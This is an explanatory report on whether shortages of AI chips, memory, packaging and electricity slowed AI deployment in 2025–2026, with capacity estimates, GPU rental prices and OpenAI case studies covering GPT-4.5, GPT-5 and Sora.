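# Whether shortages of computing power and electricity slow the deployment of AI

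## How shortages of chips and electricity can slow the use of AI

A compute shortage arises when AI developers and their customers want more computing power than the existing chips, buildings and power supplies can deliver. Large AI models run mostly on specialised chips in data centres. They need those chips and electricity both when developers build them and every time someone uses them. Chips and electricity were often in short supply in 2025 and 2026. It is less clear whether the shortages slowed the release and spread of AI, including risky uses, or mainly changed who got access to which models, and where.

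### Why heavy use is expensive

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model, and for the most capable models it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the computation required for each use of the finished model. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and every token requires some computation. Deployment means making a model available to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff.

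Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, thinks that people overlooked the cost of inference for years. In the Scientific American interview *What is the AI compute crunch*, he points out that total use is the number of users multiplied by how much each one uses AI. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as much, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Larger models need still more because each token takes more computation.

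Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows where the cost comes from. Epoch AI, a research group that Heim co-founded, calculated how fast a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The rack first processes a user's whole input in parallel and stores the intermediate results. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch all the parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes, along with the stored results for every user. One fetch of the parameters serves every request running at that moment, so at first sharing greatly reduces the time needed per user. With requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and ignoring the inefficiencies of real hardware, the rack needs about 0.87 seconds for one user and about 1.3 seconds for 870 at once. Past that point the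 processors have no idle time left, and each further user adds 1.5 milliseconds. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the time per user stops falling at about 130 users.

AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, often take inputs of that length or longer. Agents, video generation and advanced reasoning can use hundreds or even thousands of times more electricity per query than simple chat, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

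Flat-rate subscriptions suit office software, Heim says, because a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one. They suit AI less well, because someone who uses it ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much, and a $20 subscriber can easily use more than $20 worth of compute. Providers can charge by the token or ration, which means limiting use through quotas, waiting lists, weaker default models or selective access rather than by price alone. Heim's impression in the spring of 2026 was that companies preferred quotas to higher prices so that everyone kept some access, though he expected prices to rise eventually.

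Customers also compete with the developer's own researchers. Heim prefers to divide compute into research and serving, since a developer spends a great deal on experiments as well as on the final training run, and he cites reports that research took something like 60 per cent. The constraint on a provider then looks like this:

users × tokens per user × compute per token ≤ total compute × (1 − research share)

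A waiting list reduces the first term on the left, a quota the second, and a smaller default model the third. More efficient software also reduces the third, without necessarily making the answers worse. The company can increase the right side by moving computing power from research to customers. If research takes 60 per cent of the total and customers get the other 40, moving ten percentage points to customers raises serving capacity by a quarter. A shortage can therefore slow the next model rather than restrict users, or the reverse. It also comes and goes over the day, because inference peaks when people are awake while training runs around the clock.

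### The supply chain

Raising the total takes longer. It starts in a chip factory, or fab, which etches circuits into silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026, in remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to volume production. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a total of more than five years, including the development of the manufacturing technology. Quartz (2026) reported that slow environmental permits and a shortage of skilled builders delay the company further in the United States.

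TSMC also has reason to be careful about expanding. Heim says that a fab without enough customers to keep it about 80 per cent busy would bankrupt the company. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). This slow growth held back AI chips less in 2025 than it might have, because the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic output (processors without their memory) and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. As AI takes a larger share of the newest production lines, less capacity is left for them to bid away from other buyers.

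Advanced packaging comes next. It joins the processor to its memory on a thin silicon layer dense with wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. TSMC does most of this work too, but Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers took over 90 per cent of the 2025 supply, so here they had few other buyers to outbid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places the worst of the packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, with some relief afterwards as TSMC expanded. But in July 2026 Wei said packaging was again so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who might take on some of the work. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes the shortage spreading to the equipment and materials that packaging lines need, which makes it harder to add lines.

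AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that they can feed data to the processor very quickly. Inference relies heavily on this memory because the processor repeatedly fetches the model's parameters. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and according to Epoch AI, all three were effectively sold out in the spring of 2026. By then, some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Expanding production requires clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and the manufacturers have run out of them. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* reported that Samsung's memory chief, Kim Jaejune, expected significant shortages through at least 2027.

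Chips can't be used until there is a data centre to house them, and a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost tens of billions of dollars. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists equipment shortages, permit delays and construction bans among the reasons projects are held up. Half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, according to figures Bryant takes from the research firm Currence, and first-time developers were responsible for almost half of planned US capacity. Electricians are so scarce that the best earn $750,000 a year, and Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, also names skilled labour as a constraint. Neighbours can stop a project altogether, a lesson Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, draws from the cancellation of Digital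 Gateway, a large development in Virginia. Not every older building can take the new machines as it is, because by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The building then needs a grid connection, which can take years and may depend on new transmission lines. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that the number of proposed data centres adds to the delay by straining the planners and regulators who have to approve each one. Developers who would rather generate their own power face a queue for gas turbines. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings,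 gives lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers (which change the voltage of the supply) and one to two for high-end memory. Manufacturers are wary of building much new capacity because the turbine market was flat for a decade before the AI boom, and demand could fall while new factories are still in use.

A data centre needs all of these at once, so spending more on one achieves little while another is short. Observers disagree about which was scarcest in late 2026. Morgan Stanley analysts, whom Bryant quotes, thought more chips were already being made than there were places to put them, and forecast that US developers would lack about a third of the electricity needed for the chips sold through 2028. TSMC disagreed. It had inspected American power supplies and building sites, and said in October that demand for chips still exceeded supply after allowing for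 both, and that the shortage was likely to be worse in 2027. A chip maker has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two views are partly compatible, since chips can be scarce worldwide while particular buildings wait for power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, yet the agency's central forecast of data-centre demand in 2030 has stayed close to its 2025 version because of these bottlenecks.

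### What a shortage can do to a deployment

A shortage of chips or electricity can affect an AI deployment in four ways. It can prevent the deployment, so that a product never launches or is permanently shut down. It can delay the deployment. It can shrink it, so that the product arrives on time but fewer people can use it or each person can use it less. Or it can move the capability to other users, models or places without much reducing total use. The first three count here as a brake, because they make the deployment later or smaller than it would otherwise have been, while the fourth counts as redistribution.

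A shortage can both slow one use of AI and redistribute computing power to others. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) explains OpenAI's closure of its video generator Sora as a way to free compute for other work. If that is right, the shortage held back AI video while OpenAI's chips went to other uses. Epoch AI's forecast for a worldwide crunch mostly involves redistribution, with prices rising for those who will pay for the best models and everyday users shifting to smaller ones. Epoch AI also expects small models to match today's best ones before long, so for those users the loss would look more like a delay.

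Shortages of chips and electricity differ from deliberate ways of slowing a technology because nobody creates them to make AI safer. In a pause, a developer or government stops work and can set conditions for restarting. With a licence, a regulator can demand tests before release and refuse dangerous products while allowing harmless ones. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or access to them abroad, target particular countries. A shortage tends to restrict uses that need a lot of compute but earn little revenue, and these may well be harmless. The affected companies spend heavily to escape the shortage, and it ends when new capacity arrives, whether or not anyone has made the models safer by then.

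Deliberate limits can also redistribute supply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then closed that market. American chip designers were raising production at the time, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The controls probably changed where the memory went more than how much of it ended up in AI chips.

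### How to judge a case

Five questions apply to every case that follows.

- Was capacity short? Queues, quotas and sold-out suppliers are signs of it. A high price alone is not, since a company may simply charge what customers will pay.
- Did the shortage change the date or the users? A developer can be short of chips and still hold a model back for another reason, such as a failed safety test or disappointing results.
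- For how long? A few weeks matter little if nobody uses them to prepare.
- Where did the capability go instead? It may have gone to richer customers, to a rival's model, or into internal use, meaning the developer's use of its own models, including versions it has not released.
- Did the risk fall? Fewer users does not have to mean fewer dangerous ones, and some harmful uses may need very little compute.

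The second question is usually the hardest, because the people who know the answer have reasons to slant it. A company that blames caution for a late or limited release looks responsible and hints that its model is powerful enough to need the caution. One that blames popularity signals to investors that demand exceeds supply. Both explanations are less embarrassing than admitting to poor planning or a weak model. Staff at several leading AI developers did tell Albergotti in the spring of 2026 that they feared they had bought too little compute. This admission of misjudgement deserves some weight, although they partly blamed an unexpected surge in demand.

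Wei has the same difficulty when he plans factories. He believes that each customer tries to tell him the truth about how many chips it needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC checks the progress of the data centres itself. Outsiders can check some of this too. SB Energy, a developer building largely for OpenAI, advertises 8.8 gigawatts of contracted projects in its share prospectus, but Bryant points out that only a fraction is under construction and that none of its data centres is running. Whatever reason a company gives for its usage limits, a shortage of capacity is the likely cause if it tightens them at the busiest hours and loosens them soon after a new data centre opens.

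## The shortage of 2026 in numbers

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest AI chips could produce and compared this with demand. The estimate is so uncertain that it is consistent with either ample capacity or a severe shortage. The market in which companies rent chips by the hour provides firmer evidence. Chips were clearly in short supply from February 2026, and rents kept rising until the autumn. They began to fall in November but stayed far above their spring level.

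### What the chips could produce

Epoch AI counted only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in racks of 72. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, together roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how fast these racks could produce answers if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model whose design is public.

Arithmetic, rather than loading the parameters, limits how fast a GB200 rack reads prompts. For prompts of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user, while the parameters are loaded once for all users, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the loading still takes about 0.9.

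Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens, by contrast, needs 1,000 such loads, and the stored results of each prompt add about half a millisecond per user. The processors can calculate faster than the data arrives, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves out of memory, limits the writing stage.

Providers put the idle processors to work by having them read the next group's prompts while the memory is busy with the current group's answers. The time needed for each group is then whichever total is longer:

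time per group = max(all arithmetic, all data transfer)

A rack with a single user would generate about 1,150 tokens a second. With about 870 users, where the two totals are equal, it generates more than 600,000. Many providers probably also use a small "draft" model to predict several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks them all in one load. Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times, but the method only helps while memory is the limit.

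Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 published test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their advertised memory bandwidth. There was also a delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second, and the scaling-up is simple:

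400,000 tokens per second × 27,000 racks ≈ 11 billion tokens per second

The GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion tokens a second, or some 7 million a month for every person on earth. Longer prompts reduce this output sharply. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the same chips produce 6 billion tokens a second, and with 128,000 they produce only 500 million. That is 40 times less than the 20 billion, for an input only 16 times longer, because part of the computation relates every token to all the earlier ones and so grows with the square of the length.

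The lowest figure is probably too low. It is calculated as if every request were new, but a coding agent reads the same files repeatedly, and a provider can store the results of processing them instead of repeating the work. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of engineers' input is stored this way when it estimates what they could buy with their budgets.

### How much people wanted

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, very likely counting both input and output. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, about 130 million of these are output. That is less than 1 per cent of what the Blackwell chips could generate for short requests. The research firm Exponential View put worldwide traffic at about 5 billion tokens a second. At the same ratio, about 560 million of these are output, or under 3 per cent of that capacity. On these figures,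 there should have been no shortage of chips.

But much of Google's traffic consists of short summaries in search results, which small models can write, so Epoch AI also looked at software engineers, the heaviest users of AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47 per cent of developers used AI every day. If that share of engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees or spent $300 a day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

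| Input per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Share needed at 200 million | Share needed at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1% | 20% |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3% | 67% |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 40% | 800% |

The upper estimate describes what engineers might want if cost didn't matter. Apple's $300 a day is a ceiling, and most employers could not afford it, since 14 million engineers spending that much would cost about $4 billion a day. The Meta figure is better evidence because it counts tokens people used, but few companies are as rich as Meta or as keen on AI.

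The table overstates capacity by ignoring the computing power that developers keep for research, about 60 per cent of their total by the reports that Heim cites. On the other hand, it counts only the Blackwell racks, which are 40 per cent of the world's computing power. If the 60 per cent held everywhere and older chips were just as efficient, the two omissions would cancel out, and customers would have about as much capacity as the table shows. The best commercial models also cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, and if half of that was profit, as Epoch AI guesses, each token cost OpenAI nearly four times as much to produce. Moving everyone to such a model would cut the capacity in the table by almost three quarters.

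Growth rates make a stronger case for a shortage than the totals do. The arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4 times a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1 times. Since the slower of the two sets the limit in the long run, Epoch AI expects token capacity to grow 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size. Google's token count and Exponential View's worldwide estimate both grew about 10 times in a year. At those rates demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 every year:

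years until demand catches up = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

Demand catches up with capacity in four or five months if it starts at 67 per cent of capacity, in a year and a half if it starts at 20 per cent, and in more than three years if it starts at 3 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that a crunch was probably near, if not already there, especially for agents with long inputs. It noted that Anthropic had already cut its quotas at peak hours.

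The demand rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI does not know how much longer inputs became or how many of the new tokens came from small models. Ten times as many tokens from smaller models might need only a few times as much computing. Providers had also cut their prices, so some of the growth would not have happened at a fixed price. The calculation leaves out improvements in software and models, which could raise demand for large models by attracting new uses or lower it by letting small models take over old ones. The calibration is also incomplete, because the largest test runs involved systems much smaller than a full rack.

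### What renters paid

Rental demand is useful evidence of a shortage because companies have to pay for the chips they say they need. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rentals, which customers can start and stop at will, were sold out for every type of chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, sells rental data and helps AI developers find chips, so a tight market is good for its business, but its account is specific. When it asked providers for as few as 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, so a newcomer faced a wait of about five months.

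The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected the chip, which went on sale in 2022, to become cheaper to rent as Blackwell chips arrived. The March price was still below the $2.70 to $3.40 of early 2023, when the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* begins.

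A shortage may not show up in prices, because on-demand providers tend to keep their posted prices unchanged for months and run out of chips instead. SemiAnalysis' combined H100 index, which mixes posted prices with surveys of contracts, stood at $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March, although on-demand chips had sold out in between.

SemiAnalysis traces the rise mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation. Supply problems made it worse. Memory prices rose sharply in January, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped planned data centres. AI developers kept renewing their leases on old chips, which might otherwise have gone back on the market. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them.

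Rents for Blackwell chips rose faster. Tunguz, a technology investor, wrote on his blog in April that the cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three. Ornn, which compiles an index from actual rental deals, recorded the following prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and the older H200. The spring figures come from Tunguz and the November ones from SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Some of the H200 prices and both peaks are calculated from the price gaps and percentage falls in these two sources.

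| 2026 | B200, per hour | H200, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | about $2.00 |
| Late April | $4.95 | about $3.15 |
| Peak in early November | about $9.95 | about $7.80 |
| 23 November | $9.07 | $6.53 |

Rents on this scale hurt some buyers far more than others. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading AI developers get most of their rented chips through four- and five-year contracts, often for 24,000 chips or more at a time, and they had signed many of these early. They then topped up in the market for shorter contracts, where they bid against the smaller companies that depend on it. The shortage therefore favoured companies that could commit billions of dollars years ahead, which is redistribution in the sense used here. It also slowed any start-up that had to wait until September for its chips.

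The prices of contracts of different lengths give some idea of how long buyers thought the shortage would last. In April some buyers were so worried about future supply that they paid more than the current rate to reserve chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited price data from the start-up Silicon Data. By October long contracts were far cheaper than short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of data centre on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts elsewhere brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Long contracts usually come with a discount, and some of these may date from before the rise in rents. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that buyers were willing to pay high prices for immediate access to chips but did not expect to pay as much in 2028.

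### The cooling in late November

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of a broader cooldown in prices, which it had found still rising a few weeks earlier. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives details from reports by The Information, Benzinga and the Chinese outlet Cailianshe. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI chips, had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

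More reports followed within days. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented. Renters had also sublet chips in the spring, but they did so then to profit from scarcity. With rents falling and servers unsold, these start-ups seem more likely to have rented too much.

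Most of the evidence suggests that prices were not falling just because better chips had made old ones less valuable. The B300, the newest chip in Ornn's index, fell furthest, by 24 per cent from its peak in mid-October, compared with 16 per cent for the H200 and 9 per cent for the B200. SpaceX's own cuts were on Blackwell chips, though its discount on H200s for 2027 does fit that explanation. Older chips recovered in the week to 28 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded gains for the H100 and H200 as well as the B200.

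The shortage had not ended either. On 23 November the B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in early March, and the H200 twice as much as in late April. Even SpaceX's discounted $5 would have been a high price for an H200 in the spring. The cuts brought small customers' prices down to roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the extra charge for renting a small cluster had largely disappeared. Musk said in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some larger, tightly connected clusters. He has an interest in denying a glut, but SpaceX's reported cuts did apply only to small clusters.

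The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up were worth less than a tenth of its whole agreement with SpaceX. At the market rate, they cost about $240 million a month, while Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once all the agreed capacity was running, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. After early 2027, the agreement can be cancelled with 90 days' notice.

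Paid use of AI was still growing. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that customers paid for 79 per cent more tokens in November than in October. They paid 39 per cent less per token on average, so spending grew by only 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent the month before. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the falling prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work.

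Many customers moved to cheaper models, as Epoch AI had expected, but competition kept the developers from passing on the higher rents. Since late August B200 rents had risen 48 per cent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, according to Parekh, so the shortage was not visible in token prices in the autumn. Phillips doubts that the developers can make sustained profits soon at these prices.

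Part of the new supply came from chips that Chinese companies could no longer rent. A US rule had just barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and SemiAnalysis expected many of those chips to go to the United States instead. To the extent that this lowered American rents, it did so by making chips scarcer for Chinese developers. In June the bank JPMorgan had forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise by 43 per cent, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, after 10.1 million in 2025. Computing power would rise by more if the newer chips were faster. TSMC nevertheless thought the shortage would probably worsen in 2027.

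## OpenAI: GPT-4.5 in stages, stronger models kept back, Sora closed

Between February 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cited a lack of computing power three times as a reason for holding back or withdrawing a product. The first time, most subscribers waited six days for GPT-4.5. The second time, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had stronger models it could not offer, but he did not name them, which makes this case harder to judge. The third time, OpenAI permanently closed its video service Sora, and the shortage was one of several reasons.

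### GPT-4.5: a six-day wait

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, could use it that day. Altman said he had planned to include Plus subscribers, who pay $20, but that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. According to TechSpot (2025), OpenAI expected to install tens of thousands more GPUs the following week and had hundreds of thousands on order. ChatGPT users had noticed slow answers for weeks.

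GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run. Developers who used it through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* noted that these prices were 30 and 15 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, its standard model. At the API price, a $20 Plus subscription would cover about 133,000 output tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, with nothing left for input. The API price presumably includes some profit, but it shows why OpenAI could not simply switch millions of Plus subscribers to the new model.

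All Plus subscribers had access by 5 March, six days after the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025). Access widened in the same week that Altman expected the new chips, which supports his explanation. OpenAI may also have welcomed a few days in which only the $200 plan included its newest model.

The high running cost had a more lasting effect on developers. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), that it might not keep the model in the API, because it had to balance current services against building future models. It later gave that reason for its decision to drop the model from the API, in a statement quoted by Ammon News. The decision put research ahead of customers, but they lost little, since OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends two other models, GPT-4.1 and o3, whose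 input prices were less than a thirtieth of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying users until June 2026.

Disappointing results probably contributed to the withdrawal too. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5 but never got the broad improvement it wanted. OpenAI already sold smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and these often did better. One of them, o3-mini, scored 87 per cent on a mathematics competition, while GPT-4.5 scored 37. On one coding test the scores were 61 and 38 per cent, though GPT-4.5 scored higher on another. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, told Axios (2025, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*) that such results showed there were better uses for compute than training larger models of this kind. If GPT-4.5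 had clearly been the best model available, OpenAI might have found the chips to keep selling it.

The staged release almost certainly did not prevent any harmful use. Developers on every paid tier of the API could use GPT-4.5 from the first day, so anyone who wanted it for a scam or an attack could open an account and pay for it. It also seems to have been less dangerous than models already on sale. OpenAI said it scored below o1, o3-mini and the company's research agent on most of its "preparedness" evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, according to BGR's *OpenAI Launches Hotly Anticipated GPT-4.5 Upgrade For ChatGPT*. One of its strengths, persuasive writing, could have helped fraudsters, but they could also buy access through the API.

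### The order of priority after GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and gave it to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users at once. API traffic doubled within 24 hours, and more people began using the reasoning models, which need more computation per answer. Subscribers complained about tighter usage limits and about losing older models, some of which OpenAI soon restored. Within a week, Altman published an order of priority for the available capacity, which The Stack reproduced:

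1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. API customers would get the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised to them. This left room for API use to grow by about 30 per cent.
3. Users of the free version of ChatGPT would get better quality.
4. New API demand beyond that would come last.

Altman expected the fourth group's position to improve because OpenAI was about to double its stock of chips over the following five months.

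This order of priority protected existing customers at the expense of new ones. Subscribers lost no capacity overall. Free users kept ChatGPT but had to wait for a better version. A start-up that wanted to build a large new service on GPT-5 was worst off, since it might have to wait months or choose another supplier. The 30 per cent allowance was small for an API whose traffic had just doubled in a day.

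The order was poorly suited to preventing misuse. A person who wants help with fraud or hacking usually needs only a subscription or a small API account, and Altman had put subscribers first. The customers most likely to be turned away were businesses with large and probably harmless workloads. He ranked only customers, so the list does not show how much compute OpenAI was keeping for research.

### The models Altman did not name

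At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them" because it lacked the capacity (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He did not identify the models or say when they would come out.

Altman had reasons to make this claim even if it wasn't the full explanation. Critics had called GPT-5 a letdown, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described the dinner as damage control. He also told the reporters that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and having better models that it lacked the chips to release is a good argument for that spending. But the claim is believable, because capacity was plainly short that week and OpenAI had already built one model, GPT-4.5, that it considered too costly to keep in the API.

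Altman was more likely referring to the language models that OpenAI released towards the end of 2025 than to Sora 2, because he was comparing the unreleased models with GPT-5, and a video generator is hard to compare with a language model. OpenAI launched Sora 2, which needs a great deal of computation, on 30 September, less than seven weeks after the dinner. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked what had changed that December, and Brockman said that new releases had gone from handling about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent. He credited much of this to better base models, the large general models that OpenAI refines into finished products.

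If Altman meant those models or their successors, the public waited about four months for them. OpenAI should have completed most of its planned doubling of capacity by then, so the timing is consistent with a shortage. It is equally consistent with ordinary development, because OpenAI would have needed some of those months to refine and test the models and make them cheaper to run. The shortage therefore delayed their release by four months at most, and perhaps by much less.

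### Why shortages can favour internal use

A model that is too expensive for the public can still be affordable inside the company that made it. Suppose a developer has 700 million users, as ChatGPT did in August 2025, and 5,000 employees. It builds a new model that needs 15 times as much compute per token as the public one. Giving it to all users at their current level of use would take 15 times the developer's present serving capacity. Now suppose only the employees get it, and each of them uses 1,000 times as many tokens as an average user:

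5,000 employees × 1,000 × 15 = the compute for 75 million ordinary users

That is about 11 per cent of present serving capacity. A shortage can therefore delay such a model's public release for a long time, even though the developer's own staff can use it.

Keeping a model back has a clear safety benefit, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. But they may still be able to steal it, and using it inside the company also creates risks. If the model helps researchers build its successor, the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen can widen. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was already using AI to speed up its own development. It planned to introduce an automated researcher in autumn 2026 that could eventually do a research scientist's whole job. Mistakes by such a system could affect the training of later models before anyone outside the company had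 tested it.

A delayed release can also delay what the public learns about a model's dangers. OpenAI, for example, published its safety test results for GPT-4.5 together with the model. Brockman argues that society becomes resilient to AI by using it widely and building protections around it, and that a single group should not develop it in secret. By that argument, the public is less prepared when a shortage confines the best models to their makers.

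A company can go only so far in keeping its stronger models for internal use. A severe shortage restricts internal use as well, because research agents may work around the clock and the experiments they propose also need chips. Brockman said that deciding how to divide compute within OpenAI was becoming more painful over time. The company also needs revenue, and it cannot sell a model that it reserves for its staff.

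It isn't clear how much of this happened in 2025. Altman did not say what OpenAI was doing with the better models, and Brockman's examples of AI use inside the company are fairly ordinary. One engineer gives the AI a design document and gets back working code, and a member of the communications team has it summarise feedback from Slack and email. These examples show that staff relied heavily on AI, but not that they had a long lead over the public. The shortage may have kept some dangerous abilities from outsiders for a few months, and it may meanwhile have sped up OpenAI's research, but the evidence does not show which effect mattered more.

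### The closure of Sora

Sora generated short videos from written descriptions. In September 2025, OpenAI released a new version with a social app that let people put lifelike versions of themselves and their friends into videos. The app briefly topped Apple's download chart, and in December Disney agreed to license its characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The Disney deal also ended. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

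OpenAI publicly attributed its decision to close Sora partly to compute. A spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*) that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora team would continue its research for use in robotics. Brockman said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its two most important products, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sora also used a different kind of model from the GPT series, so OpenAI had to develop it separately. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator because it is built on GPT technology.

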